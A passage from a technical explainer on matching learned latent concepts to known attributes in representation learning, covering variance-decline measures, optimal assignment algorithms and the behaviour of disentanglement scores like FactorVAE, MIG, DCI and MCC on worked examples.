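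If fixing an attribute removes all of a concept's variance, the concept carries no information besides the attribute, but it may carry little information about the attribute itself. For example, a concept that is 1 for squares larger than average and 0 for the rest loses all its variance when size is fixed, although it contains only one bit about size. Mutual information complements this method by measuring how much the concept reveals about the attribute. Both methods still miss the concept that depends on whether size and brightness are on the same side of average, since fixing size leaves its variance unchanged.

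This is what the four methods give for the mixed z1, the clean z1 and a concept equal to s²:

| Measure | Mixed z1, size | Mixed z1, brightness | Clean z1, size | s², size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.43 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1.16 | 0.16 | 3.32 with ten bins | 2.32 with ten bins |
| Normalised linear weight | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
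| Variance left when the attribute is fixed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed z1 depends more on size than on brightness, by a ratio of 2 to 1 in correlation and in weight, 4 to 1 in the fall in variance, and 7 to 1 in mutual information. Someone who saw only the 0.16 bits of mutual information between z1 and brightness could easily mistake z1 for a nearly clean size concept. A table of these values therefore means little unless the tester names the measure. The corresponding values for a clean code and a shuffled one are useful for comparison.

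Fixing an attribute has practical limits too. Kim and Mnih point out that the available images may not include enough combinations to fix one attribute and vary the rest, and that the attributes have to be independent. If size and brightness are correlated, fixing size also lowers the variance of a concept that tracks only brightness. Small batches also give noisy estimates. With 100 images, the estimate of a true remaining variance of 0.8 typically falls between about 0.7 and 0.9, so the tester should average over many batches. Concepts with almost no variance need separate treatment because the ratio divides one tiny number by another. Kim and Mnih first remove latent numbers whose distribution has collapsed to the reference distribution.

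The whole table is also worth keeping, not just the concept with the lowest remaining variance for each attribute. *Raven's Progressive Matrices Completion with Latent Gaussian Process Priors* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2021) reports a β-VAE that got a perfect FactorVAE score even though two of its latent numbers each carried two attributes. The score uses only the lowest value for each attribute, so it didn't detect this overlap.

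### Concepts that are blocks of numbers

*Compositional Law Parsing with Latent Random Functions* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2022) uses the fall in variance to interpret CLAP, a model that predicts missing images in a series. CLAP divides each image's code into concepts and learns separately how each one changes through the series. For a bouncing ball, position changes while appearance stays constant. Shi and colleagues call each such pattern a law, and CLAP has a latent variable for the law of each concept. To find which variable represents which true law, they generate N batches that share the law l and compute the "variance decline".

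s(l, c) = (1/N) Σ (v̄_c − v_{l,c,b}) / v̄_c,

where the sum runs over the batches b, v̄_c is the overall variance of the variable for concept c, and v_{l,c,b} is its variance within batch b. The result is 1 if fixing the law removes all variation and about 0 if it has no effect. If we replace laws with attributes, the mixed z1 has a decline of 0.8 for size and 0.2 for brightness.

In CLAP, the table showed that for videos of two bouncing balls, the first and last of six variables encoded appearance and the other four encoded motion. Shi and colleagues used this result to exchange the balls' appearance between two videos by swapping the first and last variables.

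This formula requires a single variance per concept, but a block of numbers has a covariance matrix. We can either add up the variances of the numbers in the block or use the determinant of the covariance matrix, which also reflects how the numbers vary together. For example, a block might contain the two numbers s + b and s − b, where s is size. Each has variance 2, and fixing size lowers it to 1, so the summed variance falls by 50%. The determinant falls from 4 to 0, because once size is fixed, each number determines the other.

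The advantage of the determinant is that its relative fall stays the same if we rescale or linearly mix the numbers within a block. But it is very sensitive. If a single direction carries size, fixing size can bring the determinant close to zero, however little of the block's variance lies in that direction. In the example, fixing brightness also lowers the determinant to zero, so the table would show a complete fall for both attributes.

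Some of the other methods are easier to extend to blocks than others. Instead of a correlation, the tester can compute how much of an attribute's variance a linear rule explains using all the numbers in the block. With a predictor, the tester can add up the weights within each block. Mutual information is the hardest to extend, because splitting each of 32 numbers into only two bins gives more than four billion cells.

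### The printed formula for CRAB

CRAB, which Shi, Li and Xue (2023), in *Abstracting Concept-Changing Rules for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrix Problems*, introduced, generates the missing picture in RAVEN's puzzles and uses blocks of 32 numbers. Depending on the layout of the puzzle, it has between four and ten such concepts. Its variance decline for concept m and attribute v appears in print as

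VD(m, v) = Var(z with v fixed) / Var(z), with Var(z) = log |zᵀz|.

Here z is a table with one row per image and one column for each number in the block, and the bars stand for the determinant. Shi and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the concept encodes the attribute, and they report values close to zero for redundant concepts.

A redundant concept doesn't respond to the attribute, so its variance is about the same in both batches and the printed formula gives a ratio of about 1. With ordinary variances, a concept that encodes the attribute perfectly would have a ratio near 0. This is the reverse of how Shi and colleagues read the ratio. CLAP's formula fits their reading because it subtracts the remaining variance from the total before dividing.

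The logarithms cause a further problem because they make the ratio depend on the concept's scale. For the mixed z1 and 500 images, zᵀz is about 500 overall and 100 with size fixed, so the ratio is ln 100/ln 500 ≈ 0.74. If we multiply z1 by 0.04, which doesn't change the information it carries, the two values become 0.8 and 0.16 and the ratio becomes 8.2. A high value would now indicate that the concept encodes size, but a redundant concept would still get 1 rather than 0. The formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so for a clean size concept, zᵀz is four times as large in a batch where every square has s = 2 as in a random batch, although the concept doesn't vary within the s = 2 batch.

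Dependence is also harder to detect when a concept is a block of 32 numbers. Suppose each number contains noise with standard deviation 0.3 and the batch has 512 images, as in CRAB's training on single-object puzzles. Suppose also that one of the numbers encodes size with variance 1. Even with the means subtracted, the ratio of log determinants is about 0.98, which is close to the value of 1 for a redundant concept.

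A difference of log determinants would have the properties that Shi and colleagues describe. It is zero for a redundant concept, grows as the attribute accounts for more of the variation, and doesn't depend on scale. It is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 for the mixed z1 and size, and 0.22 for brightness. Halving these values and converting them to bits gives the mutual information, 1.16 and 0.16 bits. The plotted values in the CRAB paper probably come from such a difference or from CLAP's formula, since the printed ratio would not put redundant concepts near zero. Anyone who reuses the measure should first try it on a code with known dependence, such as the clean two-attribute encoder, to see whether high or low values indicate that a concept encodes an attribute.

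Shi and colleagues use variance decline only to match concepts to attributes, not to judge the quality of the concepts, because there is more than one valid way to divide a puzzle's rules. For example, RAVEN's rule for the number and position of objects can be treated as one rule or two. On puzzles with a two-by-two grid, CRAB spread this attribute over several concepts and left another concept redundant. A score that required one concept per attribute would penalise CRAB for this.

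This is a good reason not to penalise a model for splitting an attribute, but it doesn't apply to concepts that mix unrelated attributes. Shi and colleagues themselves describe CRAB's concepts as entangled on puzzles with one object inside another, and suggest that this made the learned rules harder to match to the right attributes. Agreement between learned and true rules was 0.39 for these puzzles and 0.73 for those with a single central object, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

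## Turning the measurements into a binary correspondence matrix

An association matrix for six attributes and ten concepts contains 60 numbers, but many later steps need a single concept for each attribute. For example, to change the size of an object in a decoded picture, a tester must know which concept to change. A binary correspondence matrix has a one wherever the tester assigns a concept to an attribute and zeros elsewhere. Testers can make these assignments by taking each attribute's largest entry in the association matrix, applying a threshold to the entries, or choosing the one-to-one pairing with the largest total.

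These methods can disagree about the same table. Suppose a model has four concepts, with these measured strengths:

| Concept | Colour | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Each entry is the mutual information divided by the attribute's entropy, so 1 means the concept determines the attribute. The entries can't be correlations if colour and size are independent, because a concept's squared correlations with independent attributes add up to at most 1, and 0.90² + 0.88² is about 1.58.

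### Taking each attribute's largest entry

The largest entries are 0.90 for colour, 0.88 for size and 0.15 for position. Concept 1 therefore gets two ones, concept 3 gets one, and concepts 2 and 4 get none. Concept 1's two ones are informative because it does carry both attributes. But the matrix doesn't show the 0.85 between concept 2 and colour.

Taking each concept's largest entry instead matches concepts 1 and 2 to colour, concept 3 to size and concept 4 to position. This matrix shows that colour is spread over two concepts, but it omits the 0.88 between concept 1 and size. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) makes a similar point about scores. Comparing the top two concepts for an attribute detects a split attribute, but detecting two attributes in one concept requires comparing the top two attributes for that concept.

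Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, call it an error to assign two attributes to one concept. On 3D Shapes, they tested β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty on dependence between its latent numbers, and found that one latent number had the most information about both size and object colour. When they required a different latent number for each attribute, they assigned size to another one.

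Their argument uses pictures of blue and yellow squares and circles. A latent number z1 is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the rest, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. A second latent number, z2, is noise in one model and predicts shape with 70% accuracy in another. The second model is closer to disentangled, since z1 only has to lose its information about shape. But the largest-entry rule assigns shape to z1 in both models, ignoring z2's 70% accuracy in the second because z1's is 75%. This is a good reason to require that each attribute be matched to a different concept when comparing imperfect models, though the double assignment can still be true as a description of z1.

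### Applying a threshold

With a threshold, every entry above a chosen value becomes a one. Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.85 gives the same fair summary of the table for the four concepts: concept 1 matches colour and size, concept 2 matches colour, and no concept matches position. Matching a concept to position would require lowering the threshold to 0.15, which would also match three concepts to size.

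*The Correlation Thresholding Algorithm for Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2025) explains when a threshold can work in factor analysis, which models many measured variables using a few hidden factors. Every pair of variables that shares a factor must be more strongly correlated than any pair that doesn't. If the two ranges of correlations overlap, every threshold misclassifies some pairs. The ranges can easily overlap for concepts and attributes, because a noisy concept that captures only one attribute may depend on it less strongly than a precise concept that mixes attributes depends on its secondary one.

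A reader needs to know both the measure and the threshold, because either can change the matrix. The mixed encoder from the two-attribute example has correlations of 0.89 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a one-to-one match, while a threshold of 0.4 gives a matrix of all ones. With squared correlations (0.80 and 0.20), both thresholds give a one-to-one match.

Some researchers also apply a usual cut-off to a whole model. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) plots the average correlation of matched pairs against a red line at the level researchers typically accept as successful recovery. The mixed encoder averages 0.89, so whether it passes depends on the cut-off chosen.

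### Choosing the best one-to-one pairing

The third method is to solve the assignment problem. Write S(a, c) for the strength between attribute a and concept c, and M(a, c) for the corresponding zero or one. The task is to maximise

Σₐ Σ_c M(a, c) S(a, c)

subject to three constraints:

- Σ_c M(a, c) = 1 for every attribute a, so each attribute gets exactly one concept;
- Σₐ M(a, c) ≤ 1 for every concept c, so no concept gets more than one attribute;
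- every M(a, c) is 0 or 1.

Because a concept's total may be zero, the model can have redundant concepts. *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2024) uses the same constraints for RAISE. If there are fewer concepts than attributes, the constraints conflict, and standard solvers match each concept to an attribute and leave the remaining attributes unmatched. An average over the matched pairs then leaves out the missing attributes. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, this average stayed perfect when they removed attributes from a clean code, as long as one was left.

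A greedy tester would start with the largest entry in the table and pair colour with concept 1, for 0.90. The best remaining concept for size is then concept 2, at 0.30, and position gets concept 3, at 0.15, for a total of 1.35. The best assignment pairs colour with concept 2, size with concept 1 and position with concept 3, for a total of 0.85 + 0.88 + 0.15 = 1.88. This total is higher because the score for size rises by 0.58 while the score for colour falls by only 0.05.

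| Concept | Largest entry per attribute | Threshold of 0.5 | Best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour, size | colour, size | size |
| 2 | none | colour | colour |
| 3 | position | none | position |
| 4 | none | none | none |

### How the algorithms find it

There are only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 pairings here, so trying them all is easy. With 20 attributes and 20 concepts there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, avoids this search by giving each concept a price, initially zero. The best concept for an attribute is then the one with the largest strength minus price. On the example it works like this:

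1. The best concept for colour is concept 1, so the algorithm pairs them.
2. The best concept for size is also concept 1. The algorithm raises the price of concept 1 until colour or size has an equally good alternative. This happens at 0.05, when concept 1 is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 for colour, the same as concept 2.
3. Colour moves to concept 2, and size takes concept 1.
4. The best concept for position is concept 3, which is free.

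The moves in step 3 form an augmenting path, a chain of reassignments that ends at a free concept and leaves one more attribute matched. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves that for a square table with n rows, the algorithm finishes after n augmenting paths.

The final prices also prove that no other pairing has a higher total. Concept 1 has a price of 0.05, and the others have a price of zero. After subtracting prices, the best possible values are 0.85 for colour, 0.83 for size and 0.15 for position, which add up to 1.83. A pairing uses concept 1 at most once, so adding the prices back raises its total by at most 0.05. No total can therefore exceed 1.88, which is the total already found. *Native Rectangular Linear Assignment with Implicit Rejection* (Siv, Reme and colleagues, 2026) gives the general proof, which requires unused concepts to have a price of zero.

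The Jonker–Volgenant algorithm also uses dual variables and augmenting paths. It starts with quick passes through the table that often settle most of the pairs. For each attribute still unmatched, it searches for the chain of reassignments that loses the least. In the example, matching size directly to concept 2 is 0.58 worse than matching it to its best concept. Matching size to concept 1 and moving colour to concept 2 loses only 0.05, so the algorithm chooses this chain. According to *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (2022), the Hungarian algorithm accepts any feasible augmenting path, whereas Jonker–Volgenant looks for the shortest. Both reach the same best total, so the choice affects only the running time.

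Many testers use the solver in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, which Siv and colleagues describe as a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm without the initial passes. It minimises the total by default, so a tester who gives it the table of strengths without setting the maximise option gets the worst pairing, with a total of 0.25. If the strengths are correlations, the tester also needs to take their absolute values first. Otherwise, a concept that tracks size perfectly but with the opposite sign scores −1, and the solver treats it as the worst match for size. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses this common combination of absolute correlations and linear assignment.

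### Forced matches

The constraint requires a concept for every attribute, so position gets a one for a strength of only 0.15. The largest number in the table, the 0.90 between concept 1 and colour, becomes a zero. One concept carries both colour and size, another mostly repeats colour, and no single concept contains much information about position. Someone who saw only the final matrix would wrongly conclude that the model has a separate concept for each of the three attributes.

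Matching produces a complete set of ones even when the table is all zeros or the encoder is a null one with random output. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) contains an accidental example of a table of zeros. Its appendix explains matching with two independent variables, x1 and x2, and a code (x2², x1²), which it treats as perfectly correlated with the variables once the order is right. But if the variables are symmetric around zero, every entry in the table is zero, as it was for size and s², and both pairings have the same total. The solver returns one of them without reporting the tie.

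### Differences that disappear

The clean and mixed encoders have the same correspondence matrix. For the mixed encoder, pairing z1 with size and z2 with brightness gives a total correlation of 1.79, while the reverse pairing gives 0.89. Stronger mixing doesn't change the matrix until the two attributes contribute equally. If z1 were proportional to 1.01s + b and z2 to s + 1.01b, each latent would have a correlation of 0.711 with its matched attribute and 0.704 with the other, and the matrix would still show a perfect one-to-one match.

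The constraints also exclude some correct answers. Suppose a model encodes an angle, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, as its sine and cosine. If all angles are equally likely, the sine has a correlation of 0.78 with the angle and the cosine has a correlation of 0. The solver therefore pairs the angle with the sine. The cosine looks redundant, but the decoder needs it to tell 30 degrees from 150. Joshi and colleagues found that the average matched correlation fell from about 0.85 with two latent numbers per attribute to about 0.65 with ten, even though the attributes remained fully recoverable. Likewise, a concept that carries two attributes can be matched to only one of them in the matrix.

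Researchers who compare two neural networks face the same problem when matching units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) paired each unit with its most correlated partner in the other network, then repeated the matching with a one-to-one constraint. Both methods gave most units the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, possibly because the networks use different numbers of units for the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that when a feature had a better partner than its assigned one, that partner was already matched to another feature. A tester can therefore run both methods and look closely at any attribute on which they disagree, such as colour in the four-concept example.

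A match between a latent number and an attribute doesn't rule out information about that attribute elsewhere in the code. Mahon and colleagues tested for this by removing the matched number and predicting the attribute from the others. For a β-VAE on 3D Shapes, a small neural network that used the whole code predicted the attributes with an average accuracy of 99.8%. Removing the matched number lowered this by only 8 points. For PartedVAE, another variational autoencoder, the drop was 60 points. A small drop means that the 1 in the matrix marks only one of the places where the attribute can be found. It doesn't necessarily mean that the code mixes concepts, because the drop would also be small if another number exactly copied a clean concept.

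When an attribute may occupy several latent numbers, the tester can match it to a group of them instead of a single one. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) describes two ways to find the groups. One uses the weights of a trained predictor. The other swaps a subset of latent numbers between two examples, decodes the results, and uses a separate trained classifier to identify what changed. Using these groups in place of manually chosen ones raised one model's scores slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70 on one task and from 0.67 to 0.71 on another. However, there are many more possible groups than single latent numbers, so a chance match is more likely.

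### Keeping the strengths and margins

The simplest remedy is to print the association matrix next to the binary matrix, or to mark the chosen pairs in the original table. Readers can then see that the 0.15 association was converted to a one and the 0.90 association to a zero.

A pair's margin is how much the best total falls when the tester forbids that pair and solves the problem again. Without the pair of size and concept 1, the best total is 1.35, so the margin is 0.53. The margin for colour and concept 2 is also 0.53. For position and concept 3, the best alternative is concept 4, which gives a total of 1.85 and a margin of only 0.03. Margins also distinguish the two encoders that have identical matrices. When computed from correlations, the margin is 2 for the clean encoder and 0.89 for the mixed encoder.

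*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the fact that an assignment with a positive margin stays the best when the entries in the table change slightly. The size of the changes it can tolerate depends on how many attributes change partners. Moving position to concept 4 involves two entries, so errors of 0.015 in opposite directions can cause a tie. Exchanging the concepts of colour and size involves four entries, and each would have to be wrong by about 0.13.

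### Allowing an attribute to stay unmatched

A tester can also leave an attribute without a concept. Each unmatched attribute then adds a fixed value t to the total, so leaving an attribute unmatched is better than pairing it with a concept at a strength below t. One method is to add a dummy concept for each attribute, with all its strengths set to t. Siv and colleagues prove that a smaller table also works. In terms of strengths, the tester raises every entry below t to t, solves the usual problem, and discards any pair whose original strength was not above t. With t = 0.5, colour and size keep their concepts and position has none.

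Siv and colleagues use a two-by-two table to show that solving the original problem and then deleting weak pairs can give a different answer from allowing attributes to stay unmatched. Suppose colour has strengths of 0.95 and 0.60 with concepts 1 and 2, and size has 0.60 and 0.05. The ordinary assignment pairs colour with concept 2 and size with concept 1, because their total of 1.20 is higher than the 1.00 from the other pairing. Both pairs are above 0.5, so neither is deleted. With the unmatched option and t = 0.50, colour takes concept 1 and size stays unmatched, for a total of 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45. Which result is more useful depends on whether the tester prefers one strong match or two moderate ones. Like any other threshold, t depends on the measure.

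### Testing the pairing on other images

Choosing the largest of several noisy numbers tends to select one that is too high. Suppose all four concepts have a true strength of 0.10 for position, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of the four measurements will average about 0.13. If the tester then fixes the pairing and measures the chosen concept again on new images, the new measurement will average 0.10.

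*ICE-BeeM* follows this procedure on real photographs, which have no recorded attributes, so it matches two trained copies of a model to each other. It learns the pairing on the first half of the test set and computes the correlations on the other half. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) recommends reporting the result on both sets. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) splits the data similarly when it allows several units to share a partner. The split doesn't prevent forced matches, but it helps avoid overstating their strength.

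Resampling shows whether the pairing is stable. The tester draws a sample of the same size from the test images, with replacement, then recomputes the association matrix and solves the assignment again. After a few hundred repetitions, the tester reports how often each pair occurred. For RAVEN, the tester should resample whole puzzles.

If the gap of 0.03 between concepts 3 and 4 has a standard error of 0.03, concept 3 will score higher than concept 4 for position in about 84% of the samples. With ten times as many images, that rises to more than 99.9%. Concept 3's strength for position would still be only 0.15, so a pair can be stable even when it is weak.

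The tester can also compare pairings from different measurements. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* matches features between two models twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. It counts a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed a threshold. A tester could similarly accept a pairing between a concept and a known attribute only if correlation and the fall in variance both lead to it.

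## Scores for the match and when they mislead

Papers that compare many models usually reduce each model's association matrix to one or two scores. Common choices are the FactorVAE score, the mutual information gap (MIG), the three DCI scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². These scores can disagree badly. For the mixed encoder from the two-attribute example, with z1 = (2s + b)/√5 and z2 = (s + 2b)/√5, they range from 0.08 to a perfect 1.0.

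### The formulas, worked on the mixed encoder

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to replace the score introduced with the β-VAE. To compute the earlier score, the tester takes pairs of images that share one attribute, averages the differences between their codes, and trains a linear classifier to predict the shared attribute from these averages. Kim and Mnih found a model that scored 100% while ignoring orientation. Three of its latent numbers encoded horizontal position, vertical position and scale. When all three differed within the pairs, the classifier could identify orientation as the shared attribute by elimination.

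The FactorVAE score uses only the concept whose variance falls the most when an attribute is fixed. Let V(j, k) be the number of batches in which the tester fixed attribute k and concept j had the lowest normalised variance. Each concept then "votes" for the attribute it goes with most often, and the score is the share of the N batches for which this vote is right:

FactorVAE score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ V(j, k).

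The model that ignores orientation now gets 0.75, because the vote is wrong for every batch with fixed orientation. For the mixed encoder, fixing size leaves a variance of 0.2 in z1 and 0.8 in z2, and fixing brightness does the reverse. The vote is always right, so the score is 1.0.

MIG compares the two concepts that have the most information about an attribute. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, write it as

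MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_top; aₖ) − I(z_next; aₖ)] / H(aₖ),

where K is the number of attributes, H(aₖ) is the entropy of attribute k, and z_top and z_next are the best and second-best concepts for it. In the mixed encoder the best concept has 1.16 bits about each attribute and the other has 0.16. With ten equally full bins the entropy is 3.32 bits, so MIG is about 1/3.32 ≈ 0.30.

The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) start from the weights R(j, k) that a trained predictor gives concept j when it predicts attribute k. For disentanglement, the tester divides each concept's weights by their sum, which gives shares P(k | j), and computes

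Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ P(k | j) log_K P(k | j).

Dⱼ is 1 if all of a concept's weight goes to one attribute and 0 if the weight is spread evenly. The overall disentanglement score is the average of Dⱼ over the concepts, weighted by each concept's total weight. Completeness applies the same formula to each attribute's weights over the concepts, with the number of concepts m as the base of the logarithm. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictor is. With linear weights, the mixed z1 has shares of 2/3 for size and 1/3 for brightness. Their entropy is 0.92 bits, so disentanglement is 0.08, and completeness is also 0.08 by symmetry.

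MCC is the average absolute correlation over the matched pairs after the best one-to-one assignment π:

MCC = (1/K) max_π Σₖ |r(aₖ, z_π(k))|.

For the mixed encoder this is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. R² ignores the assignment and asks how well a linear rule can predict each attribute from the whole code:

R² = (1/K) Σₖ [1 − E(aₖ − âₖ)² / Var(aₖ)],

where âₖ is the prediction on images not used in the fitting. Since the rule for size, s = √5(2z1 − z2)/3, is exact, R² is 1.0.

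The table adds an encoder with z1 = (s + b)/√2 and z2 = (s − b)/√2, which mixes the attributes in equal parts.

| Score | Clean | Mixed | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| R² | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI informativeness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MCC | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MIG, ten bins | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0 |

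### Why they disagree about one encoder

The scores disagree mostly because they measure different properties. R² and informativeness measure how well the attributes can be recovered from the whole code, and mixing doesn't prevent that. The FactorVAE score depends on which concept varies least, but not on how much less it varies. It stays at 1.0 until the two attributes contribute almost equally, and then drops to chance. Julka and colleagues tested this with six attributes and codes of the form (1 − α)aₖ + αaₖ₊₁. As they increased α, the FactorVAE score didn't detect the mixing, while MIG fell to zero once two attributes had equal shares.

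MCC falls slowly with mixing because even at a correlation of 0.89, 20% of the variance can still come from the wrong attribute. DCI disentanglement falls fast because entropy is high even when the shares are fairly uneven. A 2-to-1 split has 92% of the maximum entropy, and even a 9-to-1 split scores only 0.53.

Some of the disagreement comes from settings unrelated to the encoder. If the tester uses 100 bins instead of ten, the entropy doubles and the mixed encoder's MIG halves to 0.15, while the clean encoder still gets 1.0. DCI is more sensitive to such settings. The lasso penalty of λ = 0.1 from the earlier example raises disentanglement from 0.08 to 0.28. At λ = 0.15, disentanglement and completeness both reach 1.0, and the only remaining sign of mixing is an informativeness of 0.78, which most readers would attribute to noise.

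Reading several scores together is more useful than picking one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this by adding "explicitness" to DCI, which measures how simple a predictor can be and still recover the attributes. If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, as with the mixed encoder, the code recovers the attributes up to an invertible linear mixture. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, it recovers each attribute separately, up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one. The paper warns that changing a single concept isn't guaranteed to work in the linear-mixture case, since the concept most correlated with an attribute may be a mixture of several.

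### Testing the scores on constructed codes

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues published a systematic test of MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement. They didn't train any encoders. They drew attribute values at random and computed the codes from them with known formulas, so that any wrong score had to be the fault of the score. Most experiments used five attributes and 1,000 samples and averaged over five random seeds. These are the kinds of code they built, with examples in terms of size and brightness:

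| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Reordered and rescaled | −3b, s/2 |
| Bent | s³, tanh b |
| Mixed | two different weighted sums of s and b |
| Attributes missing | s only |
| Copies | 1.3s, −0.7b, 0.9s, −1.5b |
| Bent, with extra products | tanh s, b³, s × b |
| Many mixtures | four different weighted sums of s and b |
| Spread out | sin s, cos s, sin b, cos b |
| Null encoder | random numbers unrelated to s and b |

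They also varied the attributes, which could be independent, correlated, or partly redundant, with one attribute computed from others. A good score, they argue, should meet four requirements:

- for a fixed encoder, it doesn't change when the correlation between the attributes changes;
- it is 1 if the code recovers every attribute that can vary independently, and below 1 if the code has lost one;
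- it doesn't change when the code uses more concepts to recover the same attributes equally well;
- it is about 0 for a null encoder.

None of the scores met all four.

### Correlated attributes

When Joshi and colleagues raised the correlation between the attributes, the MCC of mixed codes rose as high as 0.97, close to the 1.0 of a clean code. DCI disentanglement separated mixed codes from clean ones, but it was near zero for any appreciable mixing, so a mixed code was hard to tell from a useless one. R² was unaffected.

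The two-attribute example behaves the same way. If size and brightness have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between size and the mixed z1 is

(2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ).

At ρ = 0.9 this is 2.9/√8.6 ≈ 0.99. The mixed encoder's MCC has risen from 0.89 to 0.99 although the encoder hasn't changed. Both of its concepts are sums of size and brightness, and when the two attributes are highly correlated, any such sum is highly correlated with both of them.

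The sum-and-difference encoder's MCC instead falls as ρ rises from 0 to 1. Its z1 has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each attribute, and its z2 has √((1 − ρ)/2) in absolute value. At ρ = 0 both are 0.71. At ρ = 0.9 they are 0.97 and 0.22, so MCC is 0.60, and it approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. MCC falls because one attribute has to be matched to the difference s − b, which contains only what the attributes don't share.

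This contradicts the paper's proposition that MCC for linearly mixed codes approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. The proof only covers codes of the form s + εb and εs + b, with ε between 0 and 1. The mixed encoder has this form, with ε = 0.5, but the sum-and-difference encoder doesn't, although it is also an invertible linear mixture. Even for codes the proof covers, MCC doesn't rise steadily as the correlation gets stronger. It is lowest at ρ = −ε, where the mixed encoder gets 0.87. Correlation between attributes can therefore raise or lower MCC, and a tester who doesn't know how the code mixes the attributes can't correct for it. DCI disentanglement with linear weights stays at 0.08 for the mixed encoder and 0 for the sum-and-difference encoder at any correlation.

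### Lost and redundant attributes

When a clean code loses attributes, MCC stays at 1.0, but R² falls in proportion to the number lost. If a code keeps three of ten independent attributes, its R² is 0.3.

The results for DCI disentanglement are less clear. Joshi and colleagues prove that it stays at 1 even after a code has lost nine of ten attributes, because an attribute that no concept can predict gets no weight and drops out of the average. But some of their plots show the score falling steadily as attributes are lost. The type of predictor is a likely reason, since software for tree-based predictors often rescales the weights to add up to 1 for every attribute, including those it can't predict. If a code keeps five of ten attributes, and the weights for the lost ones are spread evenly over the five remaining concepts, disentanglement is 0.35 instead of 1. Informativeness falls in either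 case, so it should always be reported alongside disentanglement.

A missing attribute isn't always a loss. In Joshi and colleagues' electrical circuit, two laws connect temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α sets how fast resistance grows with temperature. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four attributes can vary freely. A code containing just T and I therefore loses no information, but one containing just T and R loses the current.

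MCC is 1.0 for both codes. R² is higher for the complete code, as it should be, but still below 1.0, because a linear rule can't reproduce voltage, which is the product of current and resistance. If current and resistance vary independently, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, the linear rule explains 89% of the variance in voltage from T and I. The average R² is 0.97 for the complete code and 0.61 for the one without the current. In the experiments, R² and DCI disentanglement reflected the redundancy of a missing attribute when it depended on one other attribute, such as a2 = a1³, but none of the scores did when it depended on two others jointly.

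Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect code. If the list contains both a1 and a1³ and the code has a clean concept for each, a tree-based predictor can use either concept for either attribute. Its weights then spread across both concepts, and disentanglement falls below 1. A linear predictor avoids this here because each attribute has a concept that matches it exactly.

### More concepts than attributes

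Trained models often have more concepts than there are attributes on the list. When every concept was a mixture of attributes, DCI disentanglement still rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 concepts per attribute to about 0.80 with ten. A plausible explanation is that among 50 random mixtures of five attributes, a few happen to be dominated by one attribute, and the predictor can rely mostly on those. The overall score weights each concept by how much the predictor uses it, so the badly mixed concepts hardly count.

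When a code spreads an attribute over several concepts, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, MCC falls as the number of concepts grows, but DCI disentanglement stays near 1. R² dropped sharply for bent codes with extra products. Joshi and colleagues list R² as robust to extra concepts in their summary figure but not in their results table, and this drop supports the table. All the scores stayed stable only when the extra concepts were plain copies.

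The comparison in *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why the number of concepts matters when comparing models. GDLAM learns from video what changes between one frame and the next, for use in training robots, and divides its code into four groups. It scores 0.86 for modularity (whether each group carries only one attribute), 0.68 for MIG and 0.88 for DCI, while the best scores among five earlier models are 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60. But Yang and colleagues treat each earlier model's code as a single block. A block that carries several kinds of movement will score as mixed however well its individual numbers separate them, and the usual MIG formula needs at least two concepts. Splitting the earlier codes into four parts as well would make the comparison fairer.

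### What noise scores

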